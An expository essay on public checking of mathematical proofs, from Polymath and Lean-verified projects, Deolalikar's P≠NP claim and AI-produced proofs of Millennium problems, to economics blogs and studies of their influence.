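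The participants started in January 2010 and had given up by the end of 2012 without a proof. But they had reduced the problem to lists that are completely multiplicative, meaning the entry at position a × b is the product of the entries at a and b. (Strictly, the lists may be random, with complex entries of size 1.) In such a list, the sum with step d is the running total multiplied by the entry at d. That entry has size 1, so every step gives sums of the same size and only the running total matters.

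Tao's proof, *The Erdos discrepancy problem* (2015), begins with this reduction. He then used a theorem he had recently proved to show that any remaining counterexample would have to resemble a Dirichlet character, a type of periodic function. Finally, he ruled out these cases by extending a second argument from Polymath5, which had by then been inactive for nearly three years.

Tao published the proof in *Discrete Analysis*, a journal that Gowers and others had just founded. It is an overlay journal, which reviews papers but does not host them. Authors post a paper on arXiv and send the editors a link. If the editors accept it after ordinary peer review, the journal's website links to the final version on arXiv. arXiv thus handles registration, archiving and much of the awareness, and the journal adds certification. Tao's paper was the journal's first article, in 2016, when it had already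 been public for months. An overlay journal costs little to run because it does no typesetting or hosting, but its referees need as long as any others to check a proof.

### Twenty-two million questions

In the Polymath projects, somebody had to check every comment by hand. Polymath8 participants kept up with a peak of about fifty comments a day, but nobody could check thousands of software-generated proofs this way. In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to find out whether a proof assistant could do the checking instead.

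The project studied magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements to give a third. The whole numbers with addition are an example, and they obey laws such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For each ordered pair of distinct laws, the participants wanted to know whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

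A single magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second is enough to show that the answer is no. For example, rock, paper, scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Let x ◇ y be the winner when one player chooses x and the other y, or x if both choose x. The order of the players makes no difference, so the operation is commutative. But it is not associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock.

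One magma can refute many implications. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants searched by computer through all of the roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, and that 524 of these were enough to refute 96% of the false implications. For the true implications, participants used automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for proofs. They also chained results together, since if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. With this chaining, 10,657 direct proofs covered all of the roughly 8.2 million true implications.

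The participants settled the last question on 14 April 2025. About 37% of the implications are true. Perhaps two dozen of the false ones needed a special construction, and the hardest took several months and more than 4,000 lines of Lean to refute. When participants asked the same questions about finite magmas only, they settled all but one implication and its mirror image. They suspect that this implication is false.

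As with Polymath8, everyone could see what was left to do and work on one part without mastering the rest. But the organisers had chosen the problem because it suited volunteers and computers. The project's success is therefore better evidence that the method can work on a large scale than that it will solve the problems mathematicians already care about most.

### What the proof assistant replaced

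More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another. A contributor claimed a task on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and submitted a proof written in Lean. The project's server then checked the proof automatically, using two other programs to guard against proofs that exploit a loophole in Lean. A proof with a gap failed, whether it came from a professor, an amateur or a piece of software. Once a proof passed, the volunteers who ran the project reviewed the code and added it.

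This removed the need to trust contributors' proofs, but the maintainers still had to review the definitions and statements, because Lean checks only the proof and not whether the formal statement is the intended one. Checking all 22 million answers directly in Lean would have taken too long, so Lean checked the 10,657 proofs and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs worked out the rest from these. Bolan and colleagues point out that such programs could contain mistakes that only testing and users' reports would reveal. They also regret starting with too few maintainers. Contributors wrote a theory of one kind of magma before noticing that Lean's standard library already had it.

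The write-up appeared as a preprint in December 2025, eight months after the last proof, under the names of its 34 authors, including Pace Nielsen. Credit was easier to assign than in Polymath8 because GitHub records who submitted what. The authors had also hoped to turn their results into a benchmark for automated theorem provers but said they lacked the expertise. Other researchers have since used the project's laws. *Rózsa* (2026), a work on computer-checked reasoning about equations, cites tests of the theorem prover Vampire on them.

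### Open and separate work in 2026

Tao has since used a similar arrangement to translate existing number theory into Lean. In *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*, a thread on the chat site where Lean users meet, Tao (2026) thanked volunteers in January for "an immense amount of progress in just over 24 hours". They had nearly finished formalising one theorem, which he had broken into numbered lemmas for people to claim. Computer checking has limits here too. In February, when a participant hoped the project would confirm the largest known gaps between primes, Tao replied that the proofs would assume the published tables were accurate (Issai and Tao, 2026). The full computation is too large for Lean, so he asked volunteers to verify the tables only for primes up to 30, as a test of the definitions.

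In the same month as the first thread, Tao announced a crowdsourced repository for optimisation constants, according to the blog feed on TagTeam. The repository extends the idea behind Polymath8 to many constants at once. Gowers and Jason Dyer, the teacher from Polymath1, are on the team for Renaissance Philanthropy's *Polymath Plus*, a planned platform on which AI would manage the discussion, suggest ideas and verify proofs. The project has not yet reported any results.

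Polymath8's 2014 bound of 246 stood until 31 August 2026, when Stadlmann (2026), working alone, lowered it to 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*, the smallest possible improvement. She combined Maynard's approach with estimates of the kind Zhang had introduced, including variants of those from the first phase of Polymath8. Twelve years earlier, Maynard's method had made that phase's 163-page paper unnecessary for the record. Stadlmann believes that more computing power could lower the bound further.

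In 2013 people pooled improvements like these in one project, but in 2026 they posted separate preprints, and some duplicated each other's work. Hanxin Zhang posted the same bound of 240 two days after Stadlmann. Lewulis (2026), in *Clusters of primes revisited*, improved the bounds for groups of three or more primes and discovered only late in the work that someone else had a preprint on the same problem. Another preprint then improved on both. It showed that infinitely many groups of three consecutive primes fit within a distance of 20,370, down from Lewulis's 31,140.

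Other authors claim bounds below 240 for pairs of primes. *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* (Song and Yue, 2026), a preprint on the cryptographers' ePrint archive, announced 236. MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists an OpenAI release titled "Prime Gaps at Most 186". Anyone can compare these numbers at a glance, but checking the proofs takes far longer.

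## Claimed proofs checked in public

Polymath participants checked one another's comments while building a proof. Blog readers can also referee a proof that someone else claims to have finished. The best-known example began in August 2010, when Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, circulated a 102-page manuscript claiming that P does not equal NP.

### Deolalikar's claim

A problem belongs to P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Sudoku on ever larger grids is in NP, since checking a completed grid is quick, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for completing one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, in which case P and NP differ. A proof that they differ would have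 to rule out every possible polynomial-time method, including those nobody has thought of. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers $1 million for a solution to each.

Deolalikar worked with k-SAT, the problem of making each variable true or false so that a list of constraints is satisfied. In 3-SAT each constraint mentions three variables, for example "x is true or y is false or z is true". A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. Davis sent Deolalikar's abstract to a logicians' mailing list (*purported proof that P != NP*, 2010). In it, Deolalikar tied polynomial-time computation to the statistical notion of conditional independence. Roughly, he argued that if a fast method existed, a few parameters could describe the pattern of solutions. But when a random k-SAT problem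 has nearly as many constraints as it can have and still be solvable, its solutions fall into a huge number of clusters, and moving between clusters means changing a large share of the variables at once. He argued that no small set of parameters could describe such a pattern, so no fast method could exist.

### Twelve days in August

Deolalikar emailed the manuscript to 22 researchers on 6 August and asked for comments. He did not ask for secrecy, as the logician Alasdair Urquhart pointed out. ravi (2010), in *Who released Deolalikar's proof into the wild?*, quotes Urquhart's message but disputes that this made Deolalikar responsible for the publicity. Stephen Cook, who had first formulated the P versus NP question, forwarded the email to colleagues in Toronto and commented that it appeared to be "a relatively serious claim" (*Origin of the Buzz*, 2010). On 7 August the bloggers Greg and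 Kat Baker made the manuscript public.

The next day, a Sunday, Richard Lipton introduced it to readers of his blog, Gödel's Lost Letter, in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?* (2010). Lipton is a complexity theorist, who studies how much computation problems require, but he had only glanced at the manuscript. In Communications of the ACM, he recalled that he gave up his plans for a day off because Cook had used the word "serious".

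Commenters raised so many objections that Lipton and Regan collected the main ones on 9 August in *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* (2010). By then the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson had promised to add $200,000 of his own money to the Clay prize if the proof was right. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t* (2010), he presented the bet as a way to state his prediction without claiming to have refuted the manuscript.

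On 10 August, Lipton (2010) reported in *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP* that Gowers, Tao, Gil Kalai, Kenneth Regan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian were trying to work out whether the proof held. Some of them wanted a wiki to keep the discussion in order. A commenter on Slashdot's *Possible Issues With the P != NP Proof* noted that the discussion had moved from a Google document to Nielsen's wiki, which Polymath1 had used. An issues page there gathered the objections, so specialists could find the ones in their own field without reading the comments on several blogs.

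Neil Immerman, an expert in finite model theory, wrote to Deolalikar about two flaws and "a serious hole" in the argument, and Lipton published the letter on 12 August in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof* (2010). Four days later, Computational Complexity (2010), a blog on the theory of computing, described one camp that saw another bad attempt in a long series and another that still hoped the approach would lead to something important. The blogger thought Deolalikar should retract the claim until he could answer the objections. Computational Complexity's round-up on 17 August drew 95 comments. Within two weeks of the first email, readers had found what still appear to be all the major problems.

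### The XOR-SAT objection

One of the most damaging objections did not require reading all 102 pages. Complexity theorists asked what the same argument would imply about XOR-SAT, which resembles 3-SAT except that each constraint fixes whether the number of true variables among its three is odd or even. If 1 stands for true, 0 stands for false and 1 + 1 counts as 0, the constraints become equations. For example, adding x + y + z = 1 and x + y + w = 0 cancels x and y and leaves z + w = 1, so exactly one of z and w is true. A computer can keep eliminating variables this way and solve a problem with n variables in about n³ steps, so XOR-SAT is in P.

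Yet the solutions of a random XOR-SAT problem also form clusters that lie far apart once there are enough constraints. XOR-SAT has a fast method, so clustering alone does not rule one out. A valid proof would have to rely on some property that k-SAT has and XOR-SAT lacks, and Deolalikar did not identify one in his manuscript. Aaronson raised the same difficulty with 2-SAT, which has two variables per constraint and is also easy to solve. He called it the bane of many earlier attempts. In *The ethics of scientific betting*, he added that anyone with a real proof should be able to explain immediately why it fails for XOR-SAT.

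The objection was fatal to the manuscript as it stood, because an argument that proves something false must contain an error, even if nobody has found the faulty line. Only people who already knew which close relatives of 3-SAT are easy to solve, and how their solutions are arranged, could raise the objection quickly.

Immerman based his letter on a closer reading of the proof. Finite model theorists study what logical formulas can express about finite structures, and Immerman had helped to prove a theorem in the field that matches polynomial-time computations with a particular kind of formula. Deolalikar used this theorem to argue that each step of a polynomial-time computation depends only on a small neighbourhood of the input. In outline, his argument works for formulas that build up sets of single elements, but formulas for all of P may have to build up sets of pairs, triples and so on,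 which can link distant parts of the input. The argument therefore covered at most part of P.

### What the readers could not do

Deolalikar did not withdraw his claim. *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later* (Lipton, 2011) reports that Deolalikar said an expanded version answered every objection and was with a journal's referees, but would not make it public. No journal version has appeared. By contrast, when a 2024 paper presented an algorithm that seemed to threaten lattice-based cryptography, its author conceded his error within days. Readers can refute a public draft, but they can't make its author concede or release a revision.

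Researchers also cannot give every claim this much attention. They regularly receive purported proofs about P and NP and ignore most of them. Cook's remark, which Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review* describes as an impressive endorsement, reached other researchers before anyone had examined the details. Some experts doubted the proof from the start but did not say so publicly. Bacon (2010) reported in *pnp hype* that colleagues better qualified than him were generally sceptical in private. The episode is good evidence of what a field can do when its best people drop their plans for a week, but it does not show what would have happened to the manuscript without Cook's email.

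A month later, IBM researchers Ron Fagin, Ken Clarkson and Ryan Williams went through the claim in an internal presentation. Fagin then made the presentation public, as Lipton (2010) reported in *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"*.

### A published proof without agreement

A claimed proof of the abc conjecture has gone through both public discussion and a journal, and neither produced agreement. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. It compares c with the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. For 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so the product is 6, which is less than 9. Under the conjecture, c seldom exceeds the product by much. More exactly, for any power greater than 1, only finitely many triples have a c larger than the product raised to that power.

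Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a claimed proof of the abc conjecture on his own website in August 2012. It ran to more than 500 pages across four papers and relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, so few number theorists could tell where it was supposed to overcome the conjecture's difficulty. In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent a week in Kyoto discussing it with him. They concluded that the proof of one inequality, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that no small change could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had treated several copies of objects as identical when his theory keeps them distinct.

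A journal run by Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers in 2020 and published them in 2021. He was its chief editor but, according to the journal, took no part in the decision. Scholze and Stix had made a specific objection, and after the acceptance they and most other specialists still had no answer to it that they could follow. The proof was still in dispute at the start of 2026. Mathematicians normally trust journal review because they assume a referee has understood the argument, but here they had reason to doubt that anyone outside a small group understood it.

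### Ten Erdős problems that were not open

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems in his papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them at erdosproblems.com and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom objected immediately. "Open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

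Correcting this claim required knowing how Bloom used a word, not checking a proof. GPT-5 had found old solutions rather than proved something new, but its literature searches were still useful, and Tao thought such searches were where AI could help mathematicians most immediately.

A proof assistant can't show whether a result is new either. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon settled problem 707 in the same month, with a Lean proof that Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, describes as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code from their prompts. Erdős had conjectured that any finite set of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice can be extended to a more complete kind of set, and they proved that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} is a counterexample. Lean correctly confirmed that it works, but while writing the paper they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different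 counterexample in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

### Checking the statement as well as the proof

By 2026 AI systems were producing proofs that nobody could find in the literature, and the difficulty was now in checking them. In February OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A Lean proof removes much of this work, but somebody still has to read the formal statement.

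Suppose a programmer wants to formalise the twin prime conjecture in Lean as "for every n, there are two primes above n that differ by 2". If she types "for some n" instead, the statement becomes trivial, because 3 and 5 prove it for n = 1. Lean will correctly accept the proof, but that doesn't prove the conjecture. The slip is easy to spot in a statement this short, though similar slips are much harder to see in a long statement with its own definitions.

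On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another of the seven Millennium problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of a fluid can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model then formalised it in Lean in 17 hours. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and reaches infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

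Charles Fefferman's official description of the prize problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them would win the prize. A and B state that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, while C and D state that a flow can break down and allow a smooth force to act on it. OpenAI's agents proved C and D, with a force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether such a result could qualify and treated the company's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of doubt. The force does not disqualify the result, since C and D explicitly permit it. However, many people would understand the question to be about a fluid with no outside force, and OpenAI's theorem does not answer that.

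The Clay Institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. On 20 November Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, claimed a breakdown without any outside force. Their 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data that they had not released when the claim appeared, so nobody else could fully check it then.

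### Seven hundred and twenty-two manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they covered 372 groups of related results, selected from attempts at about 4,000 problems. The company had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians, which did not endorse the findings. Greiffenhagen's editors estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours. At that rate, refereeing all 722 would take one person more than three years of full-time work.

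Errors came to light within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one affected the other two, and revised fourteen more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* repeats OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The episode therefore can't show how quickly public readers catch such errors.

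By late November about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, Infobae reported. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT number theorist who had joined Polymath8 for its computer searches, expected most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thought some contained errors, possibly serious ones. He was most concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems its model had failed to solve, because without them it is hard to judge how selective the collection is.

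Some manuscripts can remain unrefuted because they are too badly written for experts to follow or referee. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician said a senior colleague had tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

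One of the October manuscripts claimed that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The much stronger Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that every zero except those at the negative even numbers has a real part of exactly 1/2. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, with a four-page note and no conventional paper.

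The Lean and Mathlib communities, the people who develop and use Lean and its shared mathematical library, certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four criteria:

| What had to be true | How people checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Number theorists and Lean experts had already vetted it for Mathlib |
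| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The library proves that statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel and several separate checkers accepted it |

Alpöge did not write the formal statement of the theorem, so he could not have made it easier to prove by changing the wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the statement in a journal article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, sixteen months before the proof appeared. Sutherland kept a public log of the checks, and unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reported that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the possibility that the proof assumed its conclusion as an extra axiom. Some repeat checks were still running on 22 November, as *Гипотеза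 Римана* (2026) noted, but none of the completed ones had found an error.

The full hypothesis implies the October claim about 7/8, so the certification settles that claim too, but it does not show that the argument in OpenAI's manuscript was right.

Mathematicians have not yet gained much understanding from either AI proof. Maynard, whose method had transformed Polymath8, told NPR that understanding was very difficult to extract from the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann argument Claude had supplied. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof in that state (Hindustan Times, *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*). Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and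 thought work on the hypothesis could now begin.

A referee who works through a proof usually learns why it is true, but dozens of people confirmed this one without having to follow it. Formal publication could therefore still add a readable explanation. The Clay Institute also requires publication, and will consider a prize only once a solution has been in a qualifying publication for two years and has won general acceptance. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that by early December no journal had published a full account of the proof and the institute had not decided how to treat work done with AI.

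In October, OpenAI announced a solution to another Millennium problem, Yang–Mills, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the theory behind modern particle physics. This time, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026), the company asked the Nobel laureate David Gross to form an independent panel, and he recruited four other specialists. They have 1,147 pages to assess and will present the solution to the rest of the profession only if they approve it.

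## Economics blogs and their move to social media

Economists have used blogs mostly to tell readers about papers and to argue over policy, whereas mathematicians have used them to build proofs and test other people's. Policy arguments are seldom settled as clearly as a proof is refuted, so it is harder to say what the economics blogs achieved. Some economists have tried to measure this by running experiments on their own profession.

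### Blogs before and after the crash

Brad DeLong of the University of California, Berkeley, was already keeping an online journal when Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok started Marginal Revolution in 2003. Several other well-known academic blogs followed within four years:

| Blog | Written by | Started | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Revolution | Cowen and Tabarrok, George Mason University | 2003 | Short daily posts and links, many to new papers |
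| Economist's View | Mark Thoma, University of Oregon | 2005 | Daily links and long excerpts from other economists |
| Econbrowser | James Hamilton, later with Menzie Chinn | 2005 | Macroeconomic data and oil prices |
| Greg Mankiw's Blog | Mankiw, Harvard | 2006 | Notes at first meant for his students |
| The Conscience of a Liberal | Paul Krugman, at the New York Times | 2007 | Macroeconomic policy, with charts and simple models |

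Bloggers could answer an argument the day it appeared, which mattered more after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. In January 2009, when Congress was considering a stimulus package, Eugene Fama of the University of Chicago posted an essay arguing that government borrowing would displace private investment. DeLong and Krugman replied on their blogs that he had misused an accounting identity. They argued that saving equals investment at every level of national income, so the identity can't show that extra spending leaves income unchanged. A journal could not have published the exchange before Congress voted.

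By June 2011, Marginal Revolution had about 36,000 page views a day and Mankiw's blog had 13,500, according to *The Impact of Economics Blogs* (McKenzie and Özler, 2011). David McKenzie and Berk Özler, who worked at the World Bank and had just started a blog there, described their paper as the first quantitative evidence on the effects of such blogs. They posted their results on their blog in instalments, beginning with *The Impact of Economic Blogs*, hoping that readers' comments would improve the paper.

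### What a link was worth

Few people read a typical working paper. McKenzie and Özler sampled papers that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) released in January 2010 and looked up their download counts in RePEc, the largest database of economics papers. The median paper had 12 downloads in its first two months, and then two or three a month.

To measure the effect of a blog link, they collected 107 papers in RePEc that one of eight blogs had linked to. Every paper had been out for at least three months, because a new paper gets attention from several sources at once. They compared each paper's views and downloads in the month of the link with its usual monthly figures, using data from up to two years on either side. They also made separate estimates for the month before and the month after.

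| Blog | Extra abstract views in the month of the link | Extra downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics | 466 | 100 (not statistically significant) |
| Paul Krugman | 447 | 83 |
| Marginal Revolution | 295 | 39 |
| Baseline Scenario | 150 | 35 |
| Economix | 134 | 20 |
| Overcoming Bias | 103 | 19 |
| Chris Blattman | 95 | 25 |
| Aid Watch | 68 | 17 |

Links from blogs increased a paper's downloads greatly but briefly. Douglas Irwin's 1997 paper on an American tariff debate of 1888 got less than one download a month until Krugman wrote about it on 16 February 2010. It had 151 downloads that month, but from April it was back to 0.8 a month. Papers showed no comparable rise in the month before a link, so the bloggers were not simply picking papers that had already become popular.

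The gain from a link also varied widely around the average. The 31 papers linked on Marginal Revolution gained between 33 and 2,908 views, and three-quarters of them gained about 314 or fewer. Only 1–2% of the blog's daily visitors clicked through to an abstract. The rate was higher on Blattman's smaller development blog, at about 4% of page views, presumably because more of its readers cared about research.

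In a 2012 revision, McKenzie and Özler showed that their method could capture only a small share of blog links to papers. Over four months in 2011, more than half of the paper links on 18 academic blogs went to papers less than three months old, and only 6% of the rest went to RePEc. They therefore asked the NBER for download figures on a few papers. A link from Krugman added 235 NBER downloads, and links from Marginal Revolution and Baseline Scenario added between 43 and 46, so the main result doesn't seem to depend on one database.

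A download doesn't show that anybody read the paper, let alone checked it. McKenzie and Özler wanted to know whether links also led to citations, and suggested that bloggers could choose at random which papers to write about. They proposed this to a couple of the most popular bloggers, who declined.

### Whether blogging earned respect

In their 2011 paper, McKenzie and Özler also examined whether blogging improved a blogger's reputation. They used a survey in which William Davis and three colleagues asked American economics professors to name living economists they regarded with respect, admiration or reverence. The survey had 299 replies, a response rate of 15%. Of the 23 economists under 60 on the resulting list, seven were regular bloggers, including Krugman, Mankiw and Cowen. McKenzie and Özler combined this list with RePEc's 500 top-ranked economists, who are ranked by downloads and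 citations. Among economists with similar rankings, regular bloggers were about 43 percentage points more likely to be on the survey list. Being in RePEc's top 50 was associated with a 34-point increase.

This is weak evidence that blogging caused the admiration. Krugman had a Nobel prize, Mankiw had written a leading textbook and Steven Levitt had co-written a best-seller, so all three would have been famous without a blog. The sample probably exaggerates the effect too. Its 514 people are apparently the top 500 plus 14 favourites from further down the ranking, so bloggers ranked below 500 were included only if they were admired. McKenzie and Özler conceded that fame from other activities might inflate their estimate, but thought the effect too large to be explained by that alone. They left the comparison out of the 2012 revision.

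### An experiment on readers

McKenzie and Özler used the launch of their blog, Development Impact, on 1 April 2011 to run an experiment. Their sample was 619 graduate students and field staff who had answered an earlier survey about development blogs. They picked 308 of them at random and sent each two emails encouraging them to read the new blog. The other 311 received no encouragement. In June they surveyed everyone again, and 445 people answered.

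By then 18% of the control group had read the blog in the past month. The emails raised that share by about ten percentage points, mainly among men and people who wanted academic research careers. They had little effect on women's readership.

Because the emails went to a randomly chosen group, comparing the two groups gives a fair estimate of the emails' effect. Dividing that estimate by the increase in readership gives the effect of reading the blog on marginal readers, who read it only because of the emails. McKenzie and Özler could not randomise people who had found the blog themselves, so they estimated the effect on the average reader by matching readers with non-readers of similar age, career plans and reading habits.

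| Outcome | Control group | Effect of the emails | Average reader, by matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of World Bank research, out of 10 | 7.7 | +0.31 | +0.44 |
| Interest in working there as a researcher, out of 10 | 7.9 | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.51 |
| Correct answers to six questions on papers the blog had covered | 0.91 | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.66 |
| Had heard of the blog's two other authors | 61% | +1 point (not significant) | +17 points |

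The emails improved people's opinion of the World Bank, but there is no sign that they taught anyone about the papers. The average reader of Development Impact, however, scored much better than similar non-readers. People who found the blog unprompted may have read it more closely, or they may have known about the papers anyway. The 2012 revision tested the second possibility by repeating the comparison with readers of Blattman's blog. Those readers knew no more about the six papers than non-readers did, which makes it more likely that Development Impact's regular readers had learned something from it. The experiment is too imprecise to rule out an equally large gain for marginal readers.

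The improvement in the World Bank's reputation is less convincing than it looks. The emails raised its rating by 0.31 points but led only about one person in ten to read the blog. If reading explains the whole rise, the people who read the blog because of the emails raised their ratings by about three points on average, which would take someone who started at the average of 7.7 past the top of the scale. World Bank economists sent the emails and called recipients the blog's "most important audience", so some recipients may have thought better of the Bank for being asked, without opening the blog.

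The claims became more modest with each version. The 2011 abstract said a blog "can transform attitudes about some of the topics it covers", although the paper found no effect on such attitudes in the full sample. The 2012 abstract instead reported a gain in knowledge for the average reader but not the marginal one. In the journal version, *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs*, McKenzie and Özler (2014) called the same finding "some suggestive evidence". Every version called the effect on views and downloads "striking". The texts don't show whether referees or blog readers prompted the changes, or whether McKenzie and Özler reconsidered on their own.

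### Nominal GDP targeting

The revision also omitted the 2011 paper's section on policy. For that section, McKenzie and Özler had asked prominent bloggers and readers of their own blog for cases in which a post changed policy, and concluded that direct influence was rare. Levitt could recall many cases where "we thought we should affect policy, but none where we actually did". The better examples looked more like journalism. Justin Wolfers, for instance, had used the Freakonomics blog to publicise a paper showing that the US Census Bureau's method of anonymising its data introduced errors. The Wall Street Journal covered the story, and the bureau corrected the data.

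This discussion came out in September 2011, a few weeks before the best-known candidate reached the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Scott Sumner, an economist at Bentley University, had started the blog The Money Illusion in February 2009. He argued that the Fed had made the recession much worse by keeping money too tight in 2008. Most economists thought that money was loose, because interest rates were low. Sumner replied that low rates can also result from a collapse in spending. He wanted the Fed to watch spending itself and target nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, which rises with both output and inflation.

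Suppose nominal GDP is 100 and the central bank promises growth of 5% a year, which means 105 after one year and 110.25 after two. A recession then cuts nominal GDP to 97 in the first year. If the bank targeted only the growth rate, it would aim for 5% growth from there, reaching 101.85 in the second year. Sumner wanted the bank to target the level, so nominal GDP would have to grow faster than 5% until it returned to the original path. He argued that people who expected this catch-up would cut their spending less in the first place.

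The idea was decades old. James Meade and James Tobin had supported versions of it around 1980, Mankiw and Robert Hall had analysed it in 1994, and Sumner himself had published a related proposal in 1989. He argued for it on his blog almost daily, answered objections in the comments and gained readers from Cowen's links.

In October 2011, economists at Goldman Sachs recommended a nominal GDP target, as did President Obama's former chief economic adviser, Christina Romer, in the New York Times. Fed policymakers discussed the idea at their meeting in early November but were unwilling to make such a large change, according to the minutes. Michael Woodford of Columbia University, a leading monetary theorist, advocated a version of the target at the Fed's annual Jackson Hole conference in August 2012. Two weeks later, the Fed announced bond purchases with no fixed end date.

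Admirers gave Sumner much of the credit for that decision, and the magazine Foreign Policy put him alongside Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, on its 2012 list of global thinkers. But the Fed did not adopt a nominal GDP target in 2012 or in its later reviews. In 2020 it accepted a milder form of catching up, which let inflation run above 2% for a while after running below it, but it dropped this in 2025. Goldman Sachs, Romer and Woodford also had the Fed's attention without the help of a blog. The dates are consistent with Sumner having revived an old academic proposal and helped to put it on the Fed's agenda, but nobody can show that the Fed would have ignored it without him.

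### From blogs to Twitter, newsletters and Bluesky

The blogs declined over several years. In July 2013 Google closed Google Reader, a service that collected new posts from the blogs a person followed. Krugman had more than 56,000 subscribers there in 2011. He stopped using his New York Times blog in late 2017 and wrote threads on Twitter instead. According to *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025), the share of topics citing Twitter on Economics Job Market Rumors (EJMR), an anonymous forum for economists, rose from about 1% in 2018 to nearly 8% in 2023. This is a rough measure of the shift because it reflects what the forum's users were looking at rather than how many blogs had become inactive, but it is consistent with a decline that was well under way by the late 2010s.

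Twitter was quicker to write for and showed posts to readers automatically. Most of the blog readers McKenzie and Özler surveyed in 2011 went to each blog's page themselves, and only 40% of the graduate students among them did so several times a week. Newsletters also brought posts to readers, by email, and let writers charge for subscriptions. DeLong moved to the newsletter service Substack. So did Krugman after he left the New York Times in December 2024, complaining that the paper had ended his newsletter there and was editing his columns too heavily. These newsletters are much like the old blogs, so long posts survived, although some are now behind a paywall.

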